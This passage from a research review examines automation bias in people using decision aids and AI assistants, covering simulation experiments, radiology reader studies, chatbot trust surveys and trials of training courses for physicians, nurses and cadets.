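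### One early failure in a working session

The experiments described so far had too few participants to provide much evidence about commission errors. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same simulation with 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and took a 45-minute test the next day. Only those who passed went on to a short practice with the aid, in which all its diagnoses were correct. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check it.

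The planned failure came after practice, at the start of the working session, when the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis for their first fault. The aid then gave five correct diagnoses in a row to some students in each half and 20 to the rest. After that, it gave each student a wrong diagnosis, and the session ended as soon as the student accepted or rejected it.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to seven people. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with such small counts, gives a probability of 0.049 that chance alone would produce a gap this large.

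The benefit also looks less durable when the students are divided by how long they had worked:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who worked for half an hour. Among those who worked for two hours, the difference was one person. The numbers are too small to show that the protection wore off, but they give little reason to believe that it lasted. Reichenbach and colleagues expected people to be more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, but found no such effect.

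In the two groups that worked for two hours, students whose system failed early opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap persisted throughout. But few people in these groups followed the final wrong diagnosis, and the share was nearly the same in both. The experiment therefore shows that an early failure led to slightly more checking over two hours and to fewer commission errors overall, but not that the extra checking prevented the errors.

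Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, in a questionnaire that also asked about other parts of the system to hide its purpose. Those who experienced no early failure started with high trust, which rose over the first three half-hour blocks as the aid kept being right. After the wrong diagnosis at the end, their trust fell slightly below its starting level. Students who experienced a failure at the start lost trust sharply at once, and five correct diagnoses did not restore it. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one error. A second failure lowered these students' trust again, but by less than the first.

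So these students kept checking nearly everything even as their trust recovered, at least within the afternoon. An evaluator who used only the trust ratings, and not the click log, would have concluded after two hours that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

### Checking everything and still following the wrong advice

Some people who followed a wrong diagnosis (a commission error) had opened every reading that contradicted it. This was true of about a fifth of the commission errors in an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, and of the majority in a later one by Manzey and colleagues. In the later experiment, 56 engineering students diagnosed faults in AutoCAMS, 42 with one of three versions of the aid and 14 without any. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of these had opened all the necessary readings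 first. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult.

Students who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis had spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit it, while those who accepted it had spent the same time on each reading as when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues called this second pattern "looking but not seeing", because they suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

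The experiment with 88 students tested this idea directly. The 2012 paper reports the same experiment with the same figures, apparently from the same people, so it is not a replication. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had decided about the final diagnosis, and the student then had to write down which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. The remaining student reported all the contradictory evidence correctly but followed the aid anyway and could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings.

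A log would record those four inattentive students as perfect checkers, and it would do the same for an officer who opened the handbook but misread it. To find out whether people really checked, a trainer can follow the Berlin questionnaire and ask them what the source said.

The errors also have different remedies. Planned failures may help people who skip readings, since such failures increased checking in all three Berlin experiments that tested them. More checking does not help people who already open every reading. Only two of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had experienced an earlier failure, so the experiment cannot show whether such experience makes people look more attentively.

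Despite these errors, the aid was worth having. The 42 students who had it diagnosed close to 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with an average of 91% for those without it. Over the 18 ordinary faults and the one that the aid got wrong, that comes to about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without. The aid would be less worthwhile if it were wrong more often, or if one wrong repair could do more harm than several correct ones could offset.

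### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which they found in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency. Manzey also co-wrote the AutoCAMS papers, which recommend that training include planned failures, although a trainer who took the 2010 conclusions at face value might leave them out.

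These experiments are consistent with the points about instructions and simple practice. Every student heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it, yet many who had received only this warning accepted wrong diagnoses or overlooked faults that the aid had missed. For comparison, the Berlin experiments had students practise with an aid that was always right, which gave them more practice but no experience of failure.

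The disagreement about training depends on what the review means by "prevent". If it means that training cannot eliminate these errors, the AutoCAMS results are consistent with it. After meeting failures, 18.2% of students still missed the first undetected fault in one experiment, and 4.5% still followed a wrong diagnosis in another. If it means that training has no effect, the results contradict it, since the rates without that experience were 80% and 20.4%. In their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest that designers of training consider giving operators practical experience of failures, so Manzey, at least, probably did not mean that training was useless.

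The size of the benefit is much harder to predict than its direction. Among students who met their first wrong diagnosis in the test, about 20% followed it in the largest experiment. In another, between 36% and 50% did, depending on which of three versions of the aid they used. In the experiment with missed alarms, the share was 74%. Everyone had received a warning and hours of practice, so these rates must depend heavily on other things, perhaps the particular fault or how the experimenters taught people to check. A planned failure cut errors by three quarters in one Berlin experiment, but trainers cannot assume they will get the same reduction.

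### What the students could already do

Before they used the aid, the students had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults. In the largest experiment, the researchers turned away anyone who failed a test of this skill. Students could also find the evidence for or against every diagnosis in the simulation, usually two to four clicks away. The planned failures thus encouraged students to use a skill they already had and did not have to teach it.

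Even these students checked less when checking took more work. In the experiment with 56 students, those who had an aid completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. The drop in the checks that took the most work was greatest with the version of the aid that carried out repairs itself. Most of those students still opened the readings but skipped the interventions. The personnel officer's checks may take an hour on the phone, and she may not understand the answer. A planned failure could persuade her to consult the handbook, but it would not teach her to interpret an exception for people with two jobs.

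Another limit, which Manzey and colleagues point out, is that habits of reliance form over months and years at work, while their experiments lasted only a few hours. The students also knew they were in an experiment, met a fault every few minutes and had no reason to think about anything except the spacecraft. Nobody followed them for more than two hours, and in most jobs the gap between a course and the first serious error is far longer.

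### Drone teams with a simulated AI pilot

The AutoCAMS aid displayed a diagnosis and waited for a decision. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested training with a partner closer to a chatbot, which people had to talk to by text message. Sixty people from Arizona State University and the surrounding area formed 30 two-person teams. Each team's navigator and photographer worked with a pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. The experimenters said the pilot was a computer program, but it was a colleague of theirs following a script in another room.

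Three kinds of training went to ten teams each, and all combined half an hour of slides with a 40-minute practice mission. The control training covered the basic tasks. In trust-calibration training, teams also learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot answered a message late, and a researcher prompted the team to resend it because the pilot might be malfunctioning. The slides for coordination training encouraged people to pass on essential information rather than dwelling on the pilot's faults, and during practice the pilot set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60.

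The teams then flew five missions. The first went smoothly, but each of the other four contained two failures. Some affected the equipment, such as a screen that lost its flight data. Others affected the pilot, which failed to understand a message or applied the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, the pilot headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

Johnson and colleagues expected calibration training to help teams overcome the pilot's failures. But teams that received it overcame no more pilot or equipment failures than the control teams, even though two of the three pilot failures called for the persistence that the training had encouraged. They were also not significantly more efficient at photographing targets. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures. It made no difference to those, but it did help teams overcome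 the pilot's failures and process targets more efficiently than the control teams.

After the last mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups. Their ratings had stayed about level since the first mission, despite the failures. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence. Calibration training would have looked like the most successful of the three courses on the single trust question, but only teams with coordination training performed better than the control group in the missions.

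Johnson and colleagues take the steady ratings as a sign that people had learned to expect failures and so were not disappointed by them. That is plausible, but nobody compared the ratings with how often the pilot was right. Without that comparison, trust that stays the same after a pilot has flown towards the enemy could be either calibrated trust or overtrust.

The trial may also have given calibrated trust little chance to matter. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so a team that doubted the pilot could either keep trying or give up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibration would help more where people can do the task another way, as the personnel officer can by opening the handbook. With only ten teams in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The small groups make its positive findings less certain too, and several of these only just reached the usual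 threshold for significance.

### Driving simulators

Car drivers resemble users of AI assistants more than trained plant operators do, because most drivers receive no formal instruction in the automation they buy. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, describes how some drivers who did not know how antilock brakes behaved were startled by them and unintentionally defeated them, which caused or worsened crashes. He proposes letting drivers experience such surprises in virtual reality first, for instance at a car dealership.

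His proposed experiment would divide drivers into two groups. One would practise only routine driving with an assistance system, while the other would also face ice, fog, sudden obstacles and the system's failures, both false alarms and missed hazards. Some exercises would show the system responding correctly to a danger the driver could not see. A driver who saw only failures might otherwise learn to override the system when it is right.

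About a month later, both groups would return for a test that mixed familiar situations with new ones. Miller would compare drivers' stated trust with whether they let the system act, and would ask them to explain what it could and could not do. His paper presents hypotheses and no results, so it is not evidence that the training works. But the study would test whether the effect of a planned failure lasts through a month without practice, and whether it carries over to failures people have not met before. The Berlin experiments left both questions open.

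## What ordinary use does to trust

Most people who use an AI assistant at work never get training that deliberately shows them its mistakes. They learn by trying it on their own tasks. Whether that is enough to calibrate their trust without training depends mainly on how often they find out that an answer was wrong.

### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues designed their spacecraft experiment around two feedback loops. The first starts with correct advice. Each time the aid is right, users trust it a little more and put less effort into checking it. Skipping a check saves time and does no harm as long as the aid is right, so they skip more. The researchers compare this to what Luedtke and Moebus call learned carelessness, in which people become careless because carelessness is repeatedly rewarded. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue.

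The second loop starts when the user notices an error. The user checks more, and trust falls sharply and recovers slowly, as it did in the spacecraft simulation. For example, the personnel officer might check every limit against the handbook in March, find them all correct and stop checking by May. If someone at the agency tells her in June that a limit she passed on was out of date, she might start checking again that afternoon and continue for weeks.

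The experiment supports only part of the first loop. Students who saw no early failure came to trust the aid more, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not reliably decline, perhaps because two hours is too short for carelessness to develop.

The second loop appears clearly when people learn the truth after every answer. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI to questions about invented facts, each with a confidence percentage. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then saw the truth. In one group, answers with higher confidence were more likely to be correct throughout, and people soon bet more and judged better. In another group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite confidence percentages of at least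 70%. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%.

Their bets stayed lower to the end, even though the confidence figures became informative again after the fifteenth answer, so they earned about 4.0 cents per question from then on, compared with the first group's 5.2. Bets measure trust imperfectly, because people could also bet that the AI was wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that ordinary use can teach people when to believe an AI if they get immediate feedback, and that a cluster of confident errors can make them too wary for some time.

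### Errors that nobody notices

The officer rarely gets such feedback. Suppose the assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions. She checks ten answers chosen at random and assumes that the other 90 were right because nobody complained. On average she will find two errors, so in her experience the assistant was right 98 times. Even if her trust matched that experience exactly, she would overtrust the assistant by 18 percentage points.

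If she counted only the answers she had checked, her estimate would be correct on average. But there is about one chance in nine that all ten would be right, and then she would see little reason to check the next ten. An error she doesn't notice affects her as a correct answer would, so it reinforces the first loop and never starts the second. As she checks less, she also finds fewer of the errors that might have made her check more. A manager who has heard no complaints after six months therefore can't tell whether the staff have become good at using the assistant or have stopped checking its answers.

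*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in experiments that people adjusted how readily they followed a language model's advice when they learned the right answers. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong in the last four trials persuaded them as often as one that had been right. The pattern was the same whether the advice came in an open-ended conversation or as a fixed hint, so the model's conversational skill alone does not explain why people missed its errors. People also tended to favor the model's answer over their own unless they were already very confident, which non-specialists seldom are.

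People might have found other clues over more than four trials. The officer will notice if the assistant contradicts itself or gives a deadline that has already passed. But if she notices only obvious errors, she might conclude that all its errors are obvious and trust its plausible answers even more.

### When a run of correct advice ends

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined what happens when a reliable aid fails for the first time. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated environmental control process. Some had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then either disappeared or gave wrong advice, while a control group worked without one. While the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. They became slower and somewhat less accurate when it disappeared,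 and their accuracy fell much further when it gave wrong advice.

This difference matters for chatbots because a wrong answer is harder to notice than an outage. If the assistant is down, the officer opens the handbook, though perhaps more slowly than she would have a year ago. If it gives her last year's limit, nothing prompts her to check. However, the experiment does not show that the earlier correct advice caused the errors, because no group received wrong advice from the start. Some people might have followed wrong advice even on the first trial.

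A study of radiologists has the same sequence of correct advice followed by errors, but with professionals working in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

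| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and the most experienced five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Expertise helped a good deal, but even this group, who could read a mammogram without any aid, got more than half of these images wrong. The average time they spent on each image also fell during the session. That would fit learned carelessness, but people also get faster as they become used to new software.

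The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how well they would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

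Readers can also miss what an AI fails to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on an eye-tracking study, says that readers found a median of 71% of cancers, but 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The officer makes the same kind of omission error when a form is missing from the assistant's list.

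These findings don't show that radiologists would do better without AI. Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated system that was wrong on 30% of the later images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not proof of what happens in practice. The review also covers a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with a real AI system and 5.0 without it. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse with AI.

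### Dependence on AI and trust in health texts

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbot users with more learned dependency are worse at telling accurate AI text from inaccurate text. Learned dependency is their term for a strong habit of turning to AI, a reliance that grows through repeated use, often at the expense of users' own critical thinking.

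Their first experiment had 338 students, nearly all in business or economics. The second had 563 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a patient's original discharge instructions beside a version generated by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some saw a version that preserved the medical content, while others saw one with critical details deliberately changed, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. They also completed a questionnaire about their dependency on generative AI.

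People trusted accurate text more than altered text, but the difference was small in the larger experiment. A person of average dependency rated the accurate text only 0.20 points higher, although the evidence of six errors was on the same screen. One reason may be that two of the four trust statements concerned AI tools in general, and reading one text gave people little reason to change their minds about those. For the students, Ahmed and colleagues report a difference of 2.1 points. The wide margin of error suggests that this figure describes a hypothetical student with a dependency score of zero, below the scale's minimum of 1, so the typical difference was probably much smaller.

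People who reported more dependency trusted the AI text more overall, and their trust depended less on whether it was accurate. With each extra point of dependency, the difference in trust between accurate and altered text shrank by 0.40 points among the students and 0.46 among the online workers. Taken literally, the second figure implies that workers about half a point above average in dependency trusted the altered text slightly more than the accurate text. Careless reading would explain equal trust in the two texts, but not greater trust in the altered one. The straight-line fit may exaggerate the effect among the most dependent people.

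Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned who saw an altered text, but not who was dependent on AI, so their finding about dependency is a correlation. Habitual use may make people less alert to errors, or people who seldom check things may become habitual users. Among the students, the trust and dependency questionnaires overlapped so much that they may have measured much the same attitude. The researchers also did not record whether anyone compared the two texts or would have acted on the altered one. The officer is in a harder position than their participants because her handbook does not appear beside the assistant's answer.

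### What frequent users know

Frequent use of an AI assistant may not teach people its limits. Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, surveyed 212 first-year engineering students at the University of Louisville during their first week of classes. The 101 students with more experience of generative AI rated their own skills higher than the others did (0.68 compared with 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1), but scored slightly lower on an 11-question test of what such systems are and how to use them (55% correct compared with 60%).

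That difference is about half a question on a test with poor internal consistency, so it is poor evidence that experience makes people less knowledgeable. It is more informative that the experienced students had no advantage. Confidence and test scores were almost unrelated (r = 0.07), so a trainer could not have identified the students who understood the systems by asking who felt competent. The survey had no question about how often the students expected an AI to be right, so it cannot show whether either group overtrusted it.

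Another survey of university students, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), found that those who engaged more with ChatGPT trusted it more, although familiarity alone did not predict trust. Students who knew little about how language models work trusted it more than those who knew a lot. These are correlations too, and people who trust a tool have a reason to use it more. But in interviews, novices described accepting its fluent answers at first and growing more critical with experience. At least some people seem to notice errors and learn from them without a trainer.

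People do not always describe their own caution accurately. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some participants who said they verified everything a language model produced also accepted its summaries uncritically. The researchers questioned participants only once and called for studies that follow users over time.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) collected data in three waves. Participants' confidence in AI-assisted solutions to a complex problem rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, without a matching improvement in their ability to solve such problems alone. They also became more discriminating about when using AI was ethically appropriate, so their views did not become more favourable across the board. The researchers interpret the rise in confidence as a move towards overreliance, but they compared it with people's ability to verify the solutions,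 not with how often the assistants were right. If the assistants improved between the waves, some of the extra confidence was justified.

Regular use may also weaken the skills people need to notice errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and the study measured skill rather than trust. But if AI did cause the decline, waiting for experience to correct overtrust could make the problem worse, because with continued use people would become less able to notice the errors that should make them more cautious.

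## What courses and warnings change

An employer who doubts that ordinary use will correct overtrust can send staff on a course or tell them to be careful. Several published studies report good results from AI courses, but most could not have shown whether the course made people better at rejecting wrong advice. To show that, a study would have to compare people who took the course with people who did not, and give both groups advice that the researchers know is wrong.

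### Who is compared with whom

To find out whether a two-hour course changes how staff treat the assistant, the personnel officer's company could train a randomly chosen half of them and then give everyone the same test with known errors in it. Because the halves were chosen at random, any large difference between their results would probably come from the course.

To test a course, a company could train all its staff and then give half of them wrong answers from the assistant. This would show how much wrong answers harm the work of trained staff, but not how the same staff would have done without training. Testing everyone before and after the course would show how much they changed, though some of the change might come from practice with the test or from a better version of the assistant. The cheapest option is to compare staff who have already taken a course with staff who haven't, but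 people who sign up for courses may have been more careful to begin with.

Everyone in the Berlin spacecraft experiments heard a warning, so those experiments can't show what it achieved.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

In the image-sorting experiment with 131 people discussed earlier, Peters and Scharlau tested whether telling people to be sceptical protects them when an AI's advice gets worse. Everyone read that the AI had done very well in a validation test but could still make some errors. The researchers told one randomly chosen group simply to use the AI's classifications. They told the other group that the AI's errors can be very obvious to humans and that intuition is a useful guide even to the less obvious ones. They asked this group to use the advice but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

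Participants then sorted 216 images. The advice was correct about 90% of the time for the first 72. Its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next 72, then returned to 90% for the last 72.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |

The sceptical group accepted only slightly less advice, whether right or wrong. With the signal-detection formulas given earlier, discrimination comes to 1.17 for the neutral group and 1.19 for the sceptical one, so the instruction did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong.

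Peters and Scharlau's own analysis is a little less favourable to the warning. They compared how well each person sorted images with the AI and without it. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice than the neutral group did, while wrong advice hurt both groups about equally. The warning also didn't help when the advice deteriorated, which was the phase it was meant for. Sorting performance fell by almost the same amount in both groups, and it recovered in both when the advice improved. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, with two kinds of image, in the laboratory and online, and only one version favoured the sceptical instruction.

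A likely reason is that a warning can help people reject a wrong answer only if they have some way of recognising it. Someone who can't tell a photograph from a generated image won't learn to by being told to look carefully. Peters and Scharlau did not check whether their participants could judge the quality of the advice, and they suggest that distrust may only help people who know the subject. If the personnel officer's manager told her to be sceptical, she could reread the assistant's answer about the earnings limit and find it just as convincing.

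The neutral group also knew that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one and doesn't show what happens to people who get no warning. Participants received the instruction only at the start, and their answers had little consequence apart from a bonus for the three best performers. Peters and Scharlau mention one study in which a disclaimer before a conversation with a chatbot left people's attitudes unchanged, and another in which disclaimers reduced overreliance. In the second study, the disclaimer stayed in view throughout, which may be why it worked.

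The experiment is a poor source on trust itself, because Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that trust rose after the advice got worse and in their discussion that it fell.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

A few sentences of instruction are weak training, and a long course might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, the trial admitted only physicians whose training included hands-on practice.

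In a trial in the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual references and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half saw the chatbot's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

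Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group would have scored about 23 points lower than the first on the other three, naming the right diagnosis first in about 62% of them. That assumption may be wrong, since a physician who caught one error might have treated the remaining advice differently. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, also reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the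 effect on those who read a wrong recommendation could be even larger.

The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to a chatbot's errors. It can't show what the training changed, because both groups had taken it and only the advice differed. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the training halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 7, it doubled the loss, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the chatbot.

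To choose between them, the researchers would also have needed untrained physicians, half given correct recommendations and half given flawed ones. The effect of the course would be the loss among the untrained minus the loss among the trained. Measuring that difference would take many more people, because both losses are uncertain and the uncertainties add up. With 22 physicians in a group, the confidence interval for the trained physicians' loss alone is more than 11 points wide. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover.

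The study also leaves unclear how much of the gap was automation bias, because no group worked without AI. The physicians with flawed advice could be misled, but they also had no correct advice on three cases. A physician who spotted every error and relied on her own knowledge might still score below a colleague whom the chatbot had pointed to the right answer. The benefit of correct advice is uncertain. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. If correct advice would have helped the Pakistani physicians as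 little, most of the 14-point gap came from following wrong advice.

NEJM Clinician uses the term "fluency trap" for the danger that plausible wording keeps readers from noticing an error. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The trial in Pakistan didn't test it either, because it did not vary how fluent the recommendations were.

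Other trials with trained physicians also had no untrained group for comparison. All 60 participants in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had AI training. So did the participants in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tested changes to the assistant itself.

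### Courses measured before and after

Three 2026 reports describe courses for people in medicine, and each measured the same people twice. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, studied an online course for practising doctors. Gouda, Sorour and colleagues, in *Empowering nursing students during AI era*, evaluated a ten-session curriculum. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted a lecture followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

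| Course | Participants | What rose | Was the response to wrong advice tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qunaibi and colleagues | 326 general practitioners and internists in 39 countries | Test scores, belief in AI's accuracy | No |
| Gouda and colleagues | 1,000 nursing students in Egypt | Knowledge and acceptance of AI | No |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 second-year medical students | Diagnostic accuracy after using the chatbot | Only indirectly, through students whose accuracy fell |

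The doctors in Qunaibi and colleagues' study took a multiple-choice test on clinical cases, watched a 90-minute course and then took a second test. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. The researchers divided the questions into two sets of similar difficulty and had half the doctors start with each, so the improvement was not due to repeated questions or an easier second test.

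But the doctors took the first test without AI and the second with GPT-4, so the 20.7-point gain combines the effects of the course and the assistant. Qunaibi and colleagues argue that the assistant alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain, and they cite Goh and colleagues, whose physicians did not improve when they got a language model without training. That comparison is weak because Goh and colleagues' physicians had to set out the evidence for and against their diagnoses, while these doctors chose from listed answers. Qunaibi and colleagues also picked GPT-4 partly because earlier research had found it good at examination-style questions. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the AI.

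General practitioners gained more than internists, 23.7 points compared with 13.7. Qunaibi and colleagues suggest that they had more room to improve because they started with lower scores. Copying the chatbot's answers would produce the same pattern, because everyone who copied would get the chatbot's score, whatever they knew before. The course did tell doctors to examine the AI's output and reasoning before accepting it. The doctors also spent longer on each correct answer than in the first test, which the researchers take as a possible sign of more careful thought, but consulting a chatbot takes time even for someone who accepts its answers without checking them.

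Qunaibi and colleagues could learn more by separately analyzing the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. If doctors did worse on those questions with the AI than without it, they were following its errors, regardless of their overall score.

The doctors' opinion of AI also rose. The share who thought it more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled, and those who had been unfamiliar with AI changed their view of its diagnostic accuracy most. Qunaibi and colleagues welcome this because they think doctors who trust AI too little will ignore useful advice. Undertrust is a real problem, but telling whether these doctors moved towards calibrated trust or past it would require comparing their estimates with GPT-4's accuracy on cases like theirs. Also, only 326 of the 1,665 eligible doctors finished, and they were probably keener on AI than the rest.

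Gouda and colleagues' nursing curriculum had ten sessions of short lectures, case discussions, brief demonstrations and reflection on ethics. One month after it ended, the students' average score on a knowledge questionnaire had risen from 15.0 to 30.3 out of 32, and their acceptance of AI from 67.0 to 122.3 out of 136. The knowledge questions covered AI's limitations and typical errors as well as its uses, so students could evidently learn about its faults while becoming much more willing to use it.

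Higher acceptance was one of the curriculum's stated goals, so it is a strange measure of safe use. On the acceptance questionnaire, students reported how useful and easy to use they found AI and whether they intended to use it, though some statements specified use with disclosure and verification. The statements were about AI in general, so the scores can't be compared with the accuracy of any particular system. Gouda and colleagues also had no comparison group and wrote both questionnaires themselves, so students may have learned which answers their teachers wanted. The researchers call for controlled studies that measure what students do.

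Hayden and colleagues came closer to measuring the behaviour that matters. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, students ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 of the 185 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. An average would have hidden the harm to those 26. The exercise can't show the effect of the lecture, since every student had heard it before the first ranking. The researchers scored the students' rankings, so a student who got worse may have followed a wrong suggestion or misapplied a good one.

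Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings only weakly support this, because a student who changes her ranking after reading the chatbot's advice is right to call it influential whether or not the change was an improvement. Asking students how likely each change was to be an improvement would have been a better test.

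### West Point cadets and civilians

Years of training in how to make decisions may matter more than hours of classes on one tool. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had been to university and were 25 or younger. West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and working with it, along with military decision-making.

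Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

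Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians did, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for practice scores, AI background, beliefs about AI, age and sex.

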